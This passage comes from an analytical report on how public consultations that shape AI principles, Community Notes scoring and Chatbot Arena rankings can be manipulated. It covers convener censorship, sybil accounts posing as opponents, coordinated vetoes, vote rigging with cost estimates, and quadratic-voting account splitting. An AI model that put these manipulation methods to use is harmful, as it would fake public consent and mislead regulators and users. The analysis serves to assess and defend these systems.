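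Merging statements removed copies but left many variations on the same theme. Thirteen statements about reliability and honesty became eight principles, which made up more than a tenth of the final constitution. An attacker who wanted to give a theme more weight would therefore do better to write variations than copies.

The merging also produced sentences that nobody had voted on. The team merged "The AI should be fair" into "The AI must be fair and impartial", which asks for more. It also combined two statements into a request for information in the "most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner". These changes look harmless, but a convener with an agenda could use the same step to bundle separate demands after voting had closed. Huang and colleagues recognise that merging and rewording can make the principles less faithful to what the public wanted, so they used several people and kept their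 changes small.

### The convener as a possible manipulator

Moderation protects a process from outsiders by giving the convener more power over the result. In Gelauff's open-ended conversations, where participants saw a growing list of statements, conveners rejected 14,310 of the 31,948 statements participants submitted, about 45%. A few large conversations raise this figure, and the median rejection rate was 30%.

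A convener could manipulate the result without fake accounts by rejecting an unwelcome statement as a duplicate, or by approving it only after most participants had left. They could also add their own statements, as conveners did during 61% of the conversations, and have Polis show their opening statements first.

A convener could also reject a statement that was getting votes they didn't want and submit it again, which would reset its vote count to zero. Gelauff found that 9.8% of the statements conveners added during a conversation closely resembled an earlier one by a participant, while only 0.2% resembled a later one. This may be innocent, since conveners can't edit statements in Polis and must replace one to correct a typing error. The data don't show whether these statements were replacements or, if they were, why the conveners made them.

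Some evidence suggests that conveners mostly remove poor statements. Gelauff compared 1,212 statements that were rejected after receiving at least ten votes with other statements from the same conversations. The share of pass votes was 6.7 percentage points higher for the rejected statements, but the share of disagree votes was not significantly higher, which suggests that people found many of them unclear or irrelevant. The comparison can't cover statements that conveners rejected before anyone voted, and those would be the easiest to suppress unnoticed.

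The convener's opening statements also matter. Both sides of the worked example come from seed statements written by the organisers of the Anthropic experiment. Huang and colleagues call the choice of seeds inherently subjective but doubt that it affected the result much, because the final list had 275 statements. The seeds may still have influenced which disagreements defined the opinion groups. Across Gelauff's conversations, 29.4% of votes on seeds were disagreements, compared with 17.0% of votes on participants' statements.

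Agora Citizen Network objects that Polis gives all moderation power to the person who starts the conversation (the convener), who could censor opinions. Participants would have trouble noticing, because Polis doesn't tell them whether the convener has accepted their statement. Gelauff recommends that conveners set and document an admission policy beforehand. To check the convener's decisions, outsiders would also need a list of every submission with the time and reason for each decision. Polis exports show which statements the convener ultimately rejected, but not when or why.

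## Can a coordinated group fake agreement across political divides?

Group-aware consensus (GAC) depends on which opinion groups Polis finds. Community Notes, X's system for user-written corrections, places each user on a line of viewpoints rather than in a group. Its bridging score measures how much support a note has beyond what raters' viewpoints would predict. A coordinated group can still fake agreement between opponents, because the algorithm infers each user's viewpoint only from how that user has rated notes.

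The method has already spread from fact-checking to public consultation. The Aligned platform and a dialogue among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders have both used it. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), the peacebuilders' dialogue kept the mathematics but replaced helpfulness ratings with votes on statements. Meta also started from X's code, but its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) describes separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus", so findings about X may not apply to Meta's system.

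### How the model discounts one-sided support

Users rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a global average, and the rater intercept iᵤ is higher for users who rate generously. The rater factor fᵤ and the note factor fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on the line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the user and note are on the same side and negative when on opposite sides. The note intercept iₙ is what remains after accounting for these terms. X shows a note only if its intercept reaches about 0.40 and its factor lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

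The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, which searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once, without being given raters' political leanings. The main axis of disagreement typically corresponds to political orientation, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford University and on the Community Notes team.

If the users' positions are known, finding a note's two values means fitting a straight line. Each user is a point, with the rater factor on the horizontal axis and the rating, minus μ and iᵤ, on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height where the rater factor is zero is the note intercept. Selvam and colleagues set μ and the typical rater intercept at 0.17 each, so a helpful rating is plotted at 0.66 and an unhelpful one at −0.34.

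Suppose the camp of 60 from the worked example is at −0.5 and the camp of 40 is at +0.5. If all 60 support the common-good statement and all 40 reject it, the line falls from 0.66 to −0.34 and crosses the centre at 0.16. With only two positions, the line passes through each camp's average, so the intercept is always halfway between the two averages.

| Statement | Support among the 60 | Support among the 40 | Note intercept |
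|---|---|---|---|
| Common good | 100% | 0% | 0.16 |
| Liberty | 0% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Divisive statement | 95% | 30% | 0.285 |
| Widely supported statement | 95% | 90% | 0.585 |

Only the last statement passes. If the larger camp grew to 6,000 people, the common-good statement would still score 0.16, so the 40 have protection that a simple majority vote doesn't give them.

The actual algorithm also penalises large values, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on the note intercept has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. A note with unanimous support from typical users on both sides therefore needs 14 ratings to reach 0.40.

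The unequal penalties also matter when only one camp votes. If everyone at −0.5 supports a note and nobody else rates it, many different lines fit the points equally well. The algorithm penalizes a steep slope less than a high intercept, so it attributes much of the support to viewpoint. In this example, the intercept cannot rise above 0.29, no matter how many people at −0.5 support the note.

### Compared with Polis

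The two attacks tried on GAC give quite different results here. The table assumes that the attacker's accounts are already in the smaller camp and that everyone else's position stays fixed.

| Attack | GAC, plain shares | Note intercept, no penalties | Note intercept, X's penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the statement with 95% and 90% support | 8 accounts | 28 | 22 |
| Adopt the statement with 95% and 30% support | 78 accounts | 20 | 28 |

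With the note intercept, it is harder to block a statement than under GAC, and easier to get one passed. The note intercept averages support across the two camps, while GAC multiplies it, so strong support in one camp can make up for doubts in the other. The comparison also depends on the pass marks, X's 0.40 and Anthropic's 0.723, which have separate origins. Making a veto harder also takes some protection away from honest members of the smaller camp. With X's penalties, 22 of them would have to join the opposition from outside to stop a statement that eight could have stopped under GAC.

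### Making accounts look like opponents

An attacker first needs accounts that appear to be on opposing sides. A user's rater factor comes from past ratings, so someone who controls several accounts can have some rate old notes as one side would and others as the opposite side would. If all the accounts then support the same note, the algorithm treats their agreement as agreement between opponents. Selvam and colleagues call this synthetic consensus.

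The researchers tested it offline on X's public data up to January 2025, which held 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Only 7.9% of the notes had "helpful" status. They trained a small model to predict a note's position from its text, then simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes. The accounts were spread between −0.4 and 0.4 on the line, which covers much of real users' range.

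The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to reach 0.40. They left out notes more than two weeks old, because X locks their status. The results depend on how far from the centre the attacker's accounts can get:

| Notes with an intercept below | Liftable with fewer than ten ratings, accounts within ±0.4 | Same, accounts within ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
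| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that accounts can take any position between −1 and 1, a wider range than the simulated accounts reached. The figure is 7.0% when limited to the positions they did reach. Few of the worst notes were vulnerable, so this attack works better for a mediocre note that already has some support. Someone who wanted an AI constitution to include a rule that nearly everybody rejects would need many more accounts.

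The estimates could be too high, because the method adds whichever single rating helps most at each step, and a better combination might need fewer ratings. They could also be too low, because the method assumes that nobody else reacts. On X, a note that reaches "helpful" status gets more attention and more ratings, which may push it back down.

### When "not helpful" raises the score

Selvam and colleagues also found that an unhelpful rating can raise a note's intercept. This happens when the existing raters are close together on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side.

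Suppose 20 users at −0.5 have all rated a note helpful. With X's penalties, the note's intercept is 0.24. If a user at −1 then rates it not helpful, the intercept rises to 0.28, because the line drops towards the new point on the far left, which makes it flatter and raises it at the centre. A helpful rating from the same user would have raised the intercept to only 0.25.

The fit is statistically reasonable, because a note that the most extreme user dislikes might appeal to people in the middle. But it is awkward as a voting rule, because an honest opponent at the far end of the line may help a note by opposing it, and an attacker can do this deliberately. The effect needs a lopsided set of raters, so it should be rare once people from both sides have voted. Laprevotte points out the reverse problem, in which an extra supporting rating lowers the intercept.

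### What one note would cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of lifting one note by adding the cost of the prediction model, the accounts and the votes. The model costs almost nothing. Each account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month on a prepaid plan. A vote takes ten seconds, or about $0.05 at California's minimum wage. Ten accounts that each cast one vote therefore cost:

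$0 + 10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50

The $30.50 estimate leaves out the work of building a rating history. At the same wage, 100 earlier ratings for each of the ten accounts would add roughly $50. The estimate also covers only one month of phone service, though accounts must be at least six months old. An attacker could spread these costs by reusing the accounts on other notes, but that would make them easier to notice. Even several times $30.50 would not deter a company or a campaign.

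Accounts make up most of the cost of an attack, so the researchers looked for a defence that would force an attacker to hold more of them. On X, users can choose which notes to rate, so ten accounts can all rate the same note. X now calculates a second score using only ratings that it solicited from contributors, and doesn't show the note if this score differs too much from the ordinary one. If X asked a random 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts to get ten into the sample, at a cost of about $3,000. That figure comes from the cost model, not from a measurement on the live system.

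The study simulated the attack against the matrix factorisation alone and left out X's other safeguards. One looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and another recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both make it harder to reuse accounts. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the line, but this adds little protection because the attack already supplies supporters on both sides.

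Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam was an intern on the same team. The researchers could therefore deploy the new check before publishing the attack, but they also had an interest in showing that the repaired system is sound. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can repeat the central calculations, but they will find it harder to judge how well the safeguards work together.

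### Suppressing one side's notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied a different attack, in which raters vote down good notes. Real data cannot show how often this succeeds, because nobody knows which notes were truly helpful. The researchers therefore simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known characteristics, generated 1.84 million ratings in a pattern that matched X's, and ran X's open-source algorithm on them.

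Their "bad raters" voted honestly on unhelpful notes but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the system broke down and every note it showed was unhelpful. When bad raters misbehaved only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to have this effect.

The sudden breakdown has to do with a filter that removes a rater if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's decisions. When bad raters are scarce, their ratings disagree with those decisions, and the filter removes most of them. Once they make up about 12% of raters, their ratings change the decisions and so match them well enough to pass.

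In a second set of simulations, the bad raters coordinated and reversed their ratings only for helpful notes from one side. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed every helpful note on that side, while the other side's notes were unaffected. The published share of the targeted side's notes fell from around 20% to 1%. In polarised populations, or where people mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

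The exact percentages may not be reliable. The simulated bad raters always know which notes are helpful, whereas real ones would sometimes guess wrong. The 12% figure comes from a single run for each setting, while the results for coordinated raters are averages over 100 runs. The algorithm also makes many mistakes without any attack. In the most favourable large simulation, it failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes.

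### Ten accounts or a fifth of all raters

Lifting a note takes ten accounts, while suppressing one side's notes takes 20% of all raters. Much of this difference comes from the number of notes targeted. The simulated notes in the study by Truong and colleagues received 92 ratings on average. If 20% of raters are hostile, each targeted note receives about 18 hostile ratings, which is not far from the handful that can lift a mediocre note. The attacker needs thousands of accounts because there are thousands of notes to suppress. X had 1.15 million raters in the June 2025 data, so 20% would be about 230,000.

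Suppressing a single note is much easier. Laprevotte simulated attacks by established accounts against a reconstruction of X's basic scorer. One account could take down 24.4% of published notes but get only 0.2% of pending notes published. Published notes are vulnerable because they tend to score just above the 0.40 threshold, with a median intercept of 0.416 in the reconstruction. Selvam and colleagues likewise found that a handful of hostile ratings could bring many notes below the threshold.

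X softens this by applying a lower threshold to notes it already shows. In some cases, a note's score must drop below 0.39 before the note disappears. A consultation that produces a list at the end has no such buffer unless the convener adds one, so an attacker could exclude a rival's statement by pushing it just below the cut-off on the last day.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte also proposed another way for notes to qualify, based on past decisions. The rule compares a new note with earlier ones on eight measures, four for each side of the line: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. The new note must match or beat each of at least five notes that X published earlier on all eight measures. It also needs a minimum amount of support, and no note that X rejected as unhelpful may match or beat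 it on every measure.

The rule then applies an *opposition margin*. It adds one imaginary hostile rating of the greatest possible weight, first on one side and then on the other, and publishes the note only if it still qualifies both times. One real hostile rating therefore cannot make the note fail the basic requirements for publication. The guarantee doesn't cover two hostile accounts, or people who withdraw their support. It also assumes that the raters' positions and the list of precedents stay fixed, so it doesn't cover accounts that build a false history.

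Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. In the replay, the rule published 105,019 notes, compared with X's 91,670, including 35,945 that X had not published. Randomly sampled raters rated these additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, about the same as the notes that only X had published (86.5%) but less often than X's published notes as a whole (90.8%).

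The attack simulations show what happens if X publishes a note when either its basic scorer or the new rule accepts it:

| Established accounts | Notes lifted, basic scorer | Notes lifted, with precedent rule | Notes suppressed, basic scorer | Notes suppressed, with precedent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 48.0% | 82.9% | 78.7% |
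| 20 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

A second route to publication makes notes harder to suppress, because an attacker has to block both routes, but easier to insert, because one route is enough. The protection against suppression is large when the attacker has one account and almost disappears at twenty. Laprevotte also tested a margin in the other direction, which requires a note to still qualify without one of its strongest supporting ratings. With this margin, the share of notes that five accounts could get published fell from 17.7% to 11.9%, but the number of added notes also fell, to 19,927.

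An attacker could also target the precedents by getting weakly supported notes published. If five such notes are added to the list, every later note has an easier standard to meet.

### What changes in a consultation about AI

An attacker needs far fewer people in a consultation. In the simulations, 5–19% of raters could suppress one side's notes. Among the 680 people who tested Aligned, that share would be 34 to 129 people. A mid-sized campaign group could supply a bloc of that size from its real members, without fake accounts.

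Participants in a consultation also arrive without a voting history, so organisers may have to infer their viewpoints from a single session. Under Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, X may count a new user's ratings only after the user has made at least ten, and many users go on to rate notes for months. In the Anthropic experiment, participants cast an average of about 38 votes each. A fake account could therefore match an honest participant's history with a few dozen well-chosen votes.

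An attacker might even skip building a voting history. The penalties pull a new user's rater factor towards zero, so the algorithm treats them as neutral. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) warn in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that such users look like the neutral evaluators whose ratings affect a note most. Neutral accounts are less useful in the worked example, where the divisive statement mainly lacks support from the smaller camp. With X's penalties, the attacker would need 55 neutral accounts to get the statement adopted, compared with 28 accounts placed in that camp, but would not have to learn how the camp votes.

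Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, match the quality scores calculated from everyone's ratings. On 45 million ratings from X, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, and simulated coordinated attacks shifted the scores less. They claim protection only against naive attacks, since a patient attacker could build a good record first. A one-off consultation would provide few past ratings to tell raters apart, and everyone starts with the same weight. The precedent rule would ignore everybody in a first consultation, because there are no earlier decisions to compare with and the rule gives no weight to raters without a history.

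A convener has some advantages over X. A typical rater on X scores fewer than 1% of the notes, whereas participants in the Anthropic experiment voted on about 14% of the final statements. More complete data make the algorithm less likely to err when raters are honest. When Truong and colleagues had 2,000 honest raters score all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. X also releases its ratings after 48 hours, which lets an attacker estimate everyone's position while voting continues, but a convener can keep the votes private until the end.

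Conveners can also decide who votes on what. If each participant received a random 38 of 275 statements and could not ask for more, an attacker would need about 72 accounts to get ten votes on a particular statement. Polis sets no such limit, so an attacker can keep voting from each account until the target statement appears. A limit would prevent this, but it would also stop honest participants from voting on more statements. It would not stop a bloc that makes up 20% of participants, because the bloc would still cast about 20% of the votes on each statement.

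A convener could not simply copy X's threshold of 0.40. The model divides a high rating between the statement, the rater and the global average, and the split depends on the penalties and on how people usually vote. Participants in Polis conversations agree with most statements, so a statement intercept of 0.40 might mean something different there.

Another option is to define the groups in advance. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process that ranks responses by their lowest level of agreement in any of those groups. OpenAI reports that every guideline this process produced with US participants had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. If the pass mark were 72% and the groups were the two camps, it would take 11 accounts in the smaller camp to block the widely supported statement and 60 to get the divisive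 one adopted.

Votes cannot move anyone between party groups, so an attacker gains nothing by building a false voting history. But if participants state their own party, an attacker can put an account in any group with one false answer. The groups also protect only the minorities the convener thought to include. A guideline could pass even if a religious minority spread across all three party groups unanimously opposed it.

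## What attacks have been seen on live systems?

The best evidence of a real attempt to manipulate Community Notes comes from journalists who analysed how five accounts behaved during the 2024 UK general election. Simulations show what a few accounts could do to a bridging score, but not whether anyone has tried.

### Five accounts in the UK election

According to the news outlet Indicator, the five accounts worked together to remove corrective notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. The group downvoted 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets. It also regularly posted "No Note Needed" notes, which tell other contributors that a tweet isn't misleading, sometimes with identical text. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election.

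Together these signs make coordination likely, although each has an innocent explanation. Five committed Conservatives who followed the same politicians would have seen many of the same notes and disliked most of them. Contributors can read each other's notes, so one may have copied another's wording. Some people follow politics only during elections. Nobody can tell from the voting pattern whether the accounts were sybils run by one person or a bloc of five people. Indicator could not establish who was behind them, and the Conservatives, Labour and X did not answer its questions.

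The attack was a veto, and it seems to have worked at least in part. Indicator found that the number of visible notes on the 84 tweets fell by more than usual, though some of the targeted notes stayed visible. So few accounts could plausibly have had an effect, given how many notes five accounts could take down in Laprevotte's simulation. But Indicator says the group's arguments were not always wrong, so some of the notes may have deserved removal.

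The evidence of attempts at insertion is weaker. ActiveFence's *Hijacking Community Notes* (2025) examined 2,018 posts promoting content from Pravda, a network of propaganda sites linked to a Russian state-led operation. Of these posts, 156 had Community Notes, and 12% of the notes supported Pravda's content. ActiveFence saw signs of coordination or deception in 58% of those, or about eleven notes. One sign was the text "NNN", which ActiveFence took for a leftover from a template. Contributors also use "NNN" to mean "No Note Needed", so it is poor evidence of fraud. ActiveFence sells services that detect such campaigns, so it has an interest in finding them.

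### How many notes disappear anyway

Notes often disappear without any known attack. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024, a period that includes most of the UK campaign. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. If each of the 84 Conservative tweets had carried one displayed note, about 25 notes would have disappeared at that rate. The number may be higher, because notes on political posts were more likely to disappear than others.

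Chuai and colleagues compared the number of ratings in the four hours before and after a note first appeared. The number rose by 39% overall, by 90% for notes that later disappeared, and by only 17% for notes that stayed up.

Most of the new ratings were favourable. Raters whose past votes resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while raters with opposite voting records became more negative. These opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in those eight hours. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the ratings opponents gave after the notes appeared, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

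Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappeared more because of partisan or strategic ratings than because of poor quality. Their rerun supports this only modestly, since removing a note's critics will usually raise its score. A bridging score is also supposed to fall when people on the other side start rating the note and disagree with it. And because X displays a note once its score crosses the threshold, some notes will appear because they happen to get favourable early ratings, then disappear as more people vote. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot clearly separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation in their data.

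Opponents can block a note without an organiser. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), Renée DiResta, who researches online manipulation, describes how influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and people and AI systems proposed notes correcting it. None of the notes won enough support from both sides to appear.

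A convener who shows the leading statements while voting is still open may see something similar to the jump in ratings on X, because the display shows a statement's opponents where their votes would count most.

### Who writes the notes

X has allowed AI systems to write notes since September 2025, but people still rate the notes. In the first seven months, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Raters found 18.0% of them helpful, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. These figures imply that AI wrote about 14% of the notes that reached the public in that period.

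The share then grew quickly, and in the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes. Indicator reported at the time that power over the programme was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

That turned out to be largely wrong. In the autumn, engineers on the Community Notes team described their own system, the Community Writer, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). They reported that it wrote 52% of the notes rated helpful in June. DiResta and the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis found in *Briefing* (2026) that by September, six accounts running it wrote 55% of all helpful notes and more than 90% of all AI notes. For months, outsiders could count these accounts' notes but did not know that X ran them.

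X published the code and a list of the accounts, and a note still needs support from raters on both sides, so this is not an attack in the sense of the UK case. Note writing was also concentrated before AI arrived. The top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes in 2024, according to an earlier analysis in Indicator. But those authors were several hundred people, and now one company writes more than half of the notes that succeed and also runs the rule that selects them.

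Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer follows the same rules as any other AI writer. Each writer must pass quality checks on 50 test notes before raters see its work. Its daily limit then depends on its net success rate, with 50 notes allowed at 10% and 500 at 20%.

DiResta argues that X still has an advantage in access and scale. The Community Writer can search X for free, while outsiders have to pay. It drafted about 240,000 notes in June, of which raters found about 3,600 helpful, and an unpaid volunteer would struggle to afford that many attempts. Counting notes it later deleted, its success rate is about 9%, which is similar to other leading AI writers' rates and lower than some prolific people's. X also forbids others to train foundation or frontier models on its content, but one of the Community Writer's models is a version of Grok that X trained on Community Notes data.

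X also gives successful AI writers information that would help an attacker. If a writer's helpful notes from the past 90 days outnumber its unhelpful ones by at least 100, it can see ratings of its own notes as they arrive, grouped by whether the raters are on one side of the line of viewpoints, on the other or near the middle. The Community Writer uses this to delete notes that are likely to fail. Someone who also controlled a set of rating accounts could see which side still lacked support and add ratings from accounts on that side, without waiting 48 hours for X's public data. Nobody has reported such an attack.

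If the convener of a consultation on AI behaviour lets language models submit statements, participants could end up, as on X, choosing mostly among statements that one operator had written and tested.

### Fake comments to a US regulator

The largest documented fraud in a public consultation took place in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the FCC received were fake, according to Axios's *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

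Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, which supported the repeal, according to WNKY's *NY AG*. That is about 50 cents per comment. In a statement carried by WBFO (2021), James said that marketing companies had lured people to websites with free gifts, taken their identities and made up the responses. Checking that each name belonged to a real person would therefore not have stopped these comments.

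The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a single college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million comments, almost as many as a campaign costing millions of dollars had produced. The student's comments supported keeping the net neutrality rules, so the fake comments were not all on one side.

The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules in December 2017. It is unclear whether the fake comments affected the decision, because US agencies must consider public comments but do not count them as votes. The industry campaign could create an impression of public support, but no number of comments would have forced a particular decision. In a simple majority vote, the same 18 million entries could have decided the result.

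New York was investigating the comments by the end of 2017 but did not publish its full findings until 2021, more than three years after the repeal. FCC commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel wrote that the agency "is hiding what it knows about the fraud in our record", as Fortune (2018) reported. The state secured $4.4 million from three marketing companies, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

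### Vote rigging on AI leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. AI companies have a commercial interest in the ranking, which makes it a more obvious target than a consultation about an AI's principles. But almost all the evidence of manipulation comes from simulations.

An attacker who wants to promote one model must first recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, shows that a simple classifier based on the words in an answer could identify a given model with more than 95% accuracy when the researchers chose suitable prompts.

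The researchers then added votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard. Moving one model from second to first place took 696 votes, and moving another from fifth to first took 3,127. To cast those votes, an attacker would have had to start about 45,000 conversations in the first case and 206,000 in the second, because the site picks both models at random and the target rarely appears. With random assignment, an attacker therefore needed about 65 conversations for each useful vote. X gets the same kind of protection by asking a random sample of contributors to rate a note.

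A different strategy gets around much of this protection. The ranking method estimates every model's strength from all the results together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested such attacks on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. Hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a model's rank, far fewer than when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target. A consultation might have the same weakness if it infers participants' positions from all their votes, since votes on one statement can then change how the rule treats votes on another. Scoring each statement separately would avoid this.

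Careless voters can do similar damage. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) shows that if 10% of votes are of poor quality, some models can move by up to five places, whether the voters are hostile or indifferent. When the top two models are close, far fewer votes can change the result. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, 2026) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. The researchers had searched for the votes that most affected the ranking, and the ones they removed were not fraudulent.

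Chatbot Arena's operators said in the 2025 study by Google and its partners that they were not aware of any attempts to manipulate the ranking. They already had bot protection and limits on how fast people could vote, and were adding logins and further checks. An anonymous forum user claims to have won more than $10,000 on prediction markets by rigging the ranking, but this is unconfirmed. If true, it would show that people may manipulate a vote to profit from bets on it, even if they don't care about AI.

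Companies with models on Chatbot Arena may not need to guess which answers are theirs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, points out that it told companies when testing began and disclosed their models' aliases, which could make manipulation easier. The study did not look for rigged votes, so it does not show whether any company used this information to manipulate the rankings.

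### Two Polis datasets

There is less public evidence of attacks on Polis. Gelauff removed two of the 271 conversations in the collection (0.7%) over concerns about vote integrity. That share is a poor guide to how common attacks are, because Gelauff found the conversations by searching for published reports, and a convener whose consultation had gone badly wrong might not publish one. Cleaning the data would also tend to miss subtle attacks, such as the veto by eight imitators.

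### How the cases came to light

| Case | Who was responsible | Aim | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK election notes | Five accounts, owners unknown | Veto | Journalists |
| FCC comments | An industry campaign and a student | A false show of public support | A state attorney general |
| Chatbot Arena | No confirmed attacker | Insertion, in simulations | Academic and company researchers |
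| Two Polis conversations | Unknown | Unknown | A researcher cleaning the data |

In each case outsiders first reported the attack, and in the UK case they did so only after the election. Conveners may catch other attacks early and not disclose them, so they are probably more vigilant than the public record suggests. Still, a convener that keeps the votes private cannot rely on journalists or academics to find attacks its own staff have missed.

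Coordination was easier to detect from voting data than the organiser was to identify. Indicator could link five accounts but not name their owners, and observers thought hobbyists had built X's own AI writers until X described its system. Tracing the money in the FCC case required a state investigation with legal powers.

The attackers also made mistakes that others could avoid. The UK group reused its wording, but a language model can now write five different versions in seconds. The marketing companies used the names of real people, who could find comments they had never written and complain. Using invented names would avoid that risk, and Polis doesn't require a name under its default settings.

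## Does quadratic voting survive split identities and pooled credits?

Unlike simple majority and GAC, quadratic voting lets participants show how strongly they feel about a statement. Casting v votes on a statement uses v² credits, so someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one statement, five on each of four, or one on each of a hundred.

This can help the camp of 40 in the worked example. Suppose there are ten statements, people can vote for or against each, and fractions of a vote are allowed. The 60 care about all ten equally, so each spends 10 credits per statement, which buys 3.16 votes. The 40 each spend all 100 of their credits on liberty, which buys 10 votes. Liberty then passes by 400 votes to 190, although it lost by 60 to 40 under simple majority, but the 40 have no say on the other nine statements. The 60 could have blocked liberty by spending 45 credits each on it.

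### Why the price is a square

Quadratic voting charges v² for v votes so that people vote in proportion to how much they care. Suppose a voter values a result at u, and each extra vote has a probability p of deciding it. Casting v votes then brings an expected gain of p × u × v. The voter does best by buying votes until the next one costs as much as it is expected to bring, which happens at v = pu/2. If everyone faces the same p, each person's votes are proportional to the value they place on the result, so the side with more at stake in total wins.

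The economist Glen Weyl and the mathematician Steven Lalley modelled quadratic voting as a game in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014). They proved that the result approaches the efficient one as the number of voters grows. The proof assumes that voters' values are independent of each other, that everyone acts alone, and that each person has only one account.

In Lalley and Weyl's model, voters pay with money, whereas participants in a consultation usually get free credits, so someone who cares deeply about AI has the same budget as someone who hardly cares. The votes show which statements matter most to each person, but not who has the most at stake.

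### One person with several accounts

A person who puts 100 credits on one statement from a single account gets 10 votes. Splitting those credits equally over four accounts gives each account 25 credits and 5 votes, for a total of 20 votes. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a paper on voting in blockchain organisations, generalises this to w tokens spread over n accounts, which yield √(nw) votes, or √n times as many as a single account.

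The attack is stronger still if the convener gives every account its own budget, because each fake account then adds another 10 votes.

| Accounts | Votes from 100 credits split between them | Votes if each account gets 100 credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 50 | 250 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

With 100 accounts and one credit in each, every credit buys a full vote and the rising price no longer has any effect.

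Fake accounts also gain from concentrating their credits while honest people spread theirs. If all 100 honest participants spend evenly on ten statements, liberty is behind by only 63 votes, and an attacker can overcome that with seven accounts instead of the 21 needed under simple majority. Passing a statement that all 100 oppose would take 32 accounts instead of 101. On a list of 275 statements, like Anthropic's, each person would have 0.6 votes per statement if they spread their credits evenly, so seven accounts could outvote all 100. Real participants would skip many statements and save credits for the ones they care about, which would make the attack harder.

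Clone statements can use up an opponent's credits. Suppose the ballot contains four versions of the liberty statement, and the 40 secretly agree to put all their credits on one of them. The 60 don't know which, so each of them puts 25 credits against every version, which gives 300 votes against each. The chosen version passes by 400 votes to 300. To be sure of blocking it, each of the 60 would have to spend about 45 credits on every version, or 180 in total, but each has only 100. A convener can prevent this by merging the versions before the vote.

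### Ten people with ten favourites

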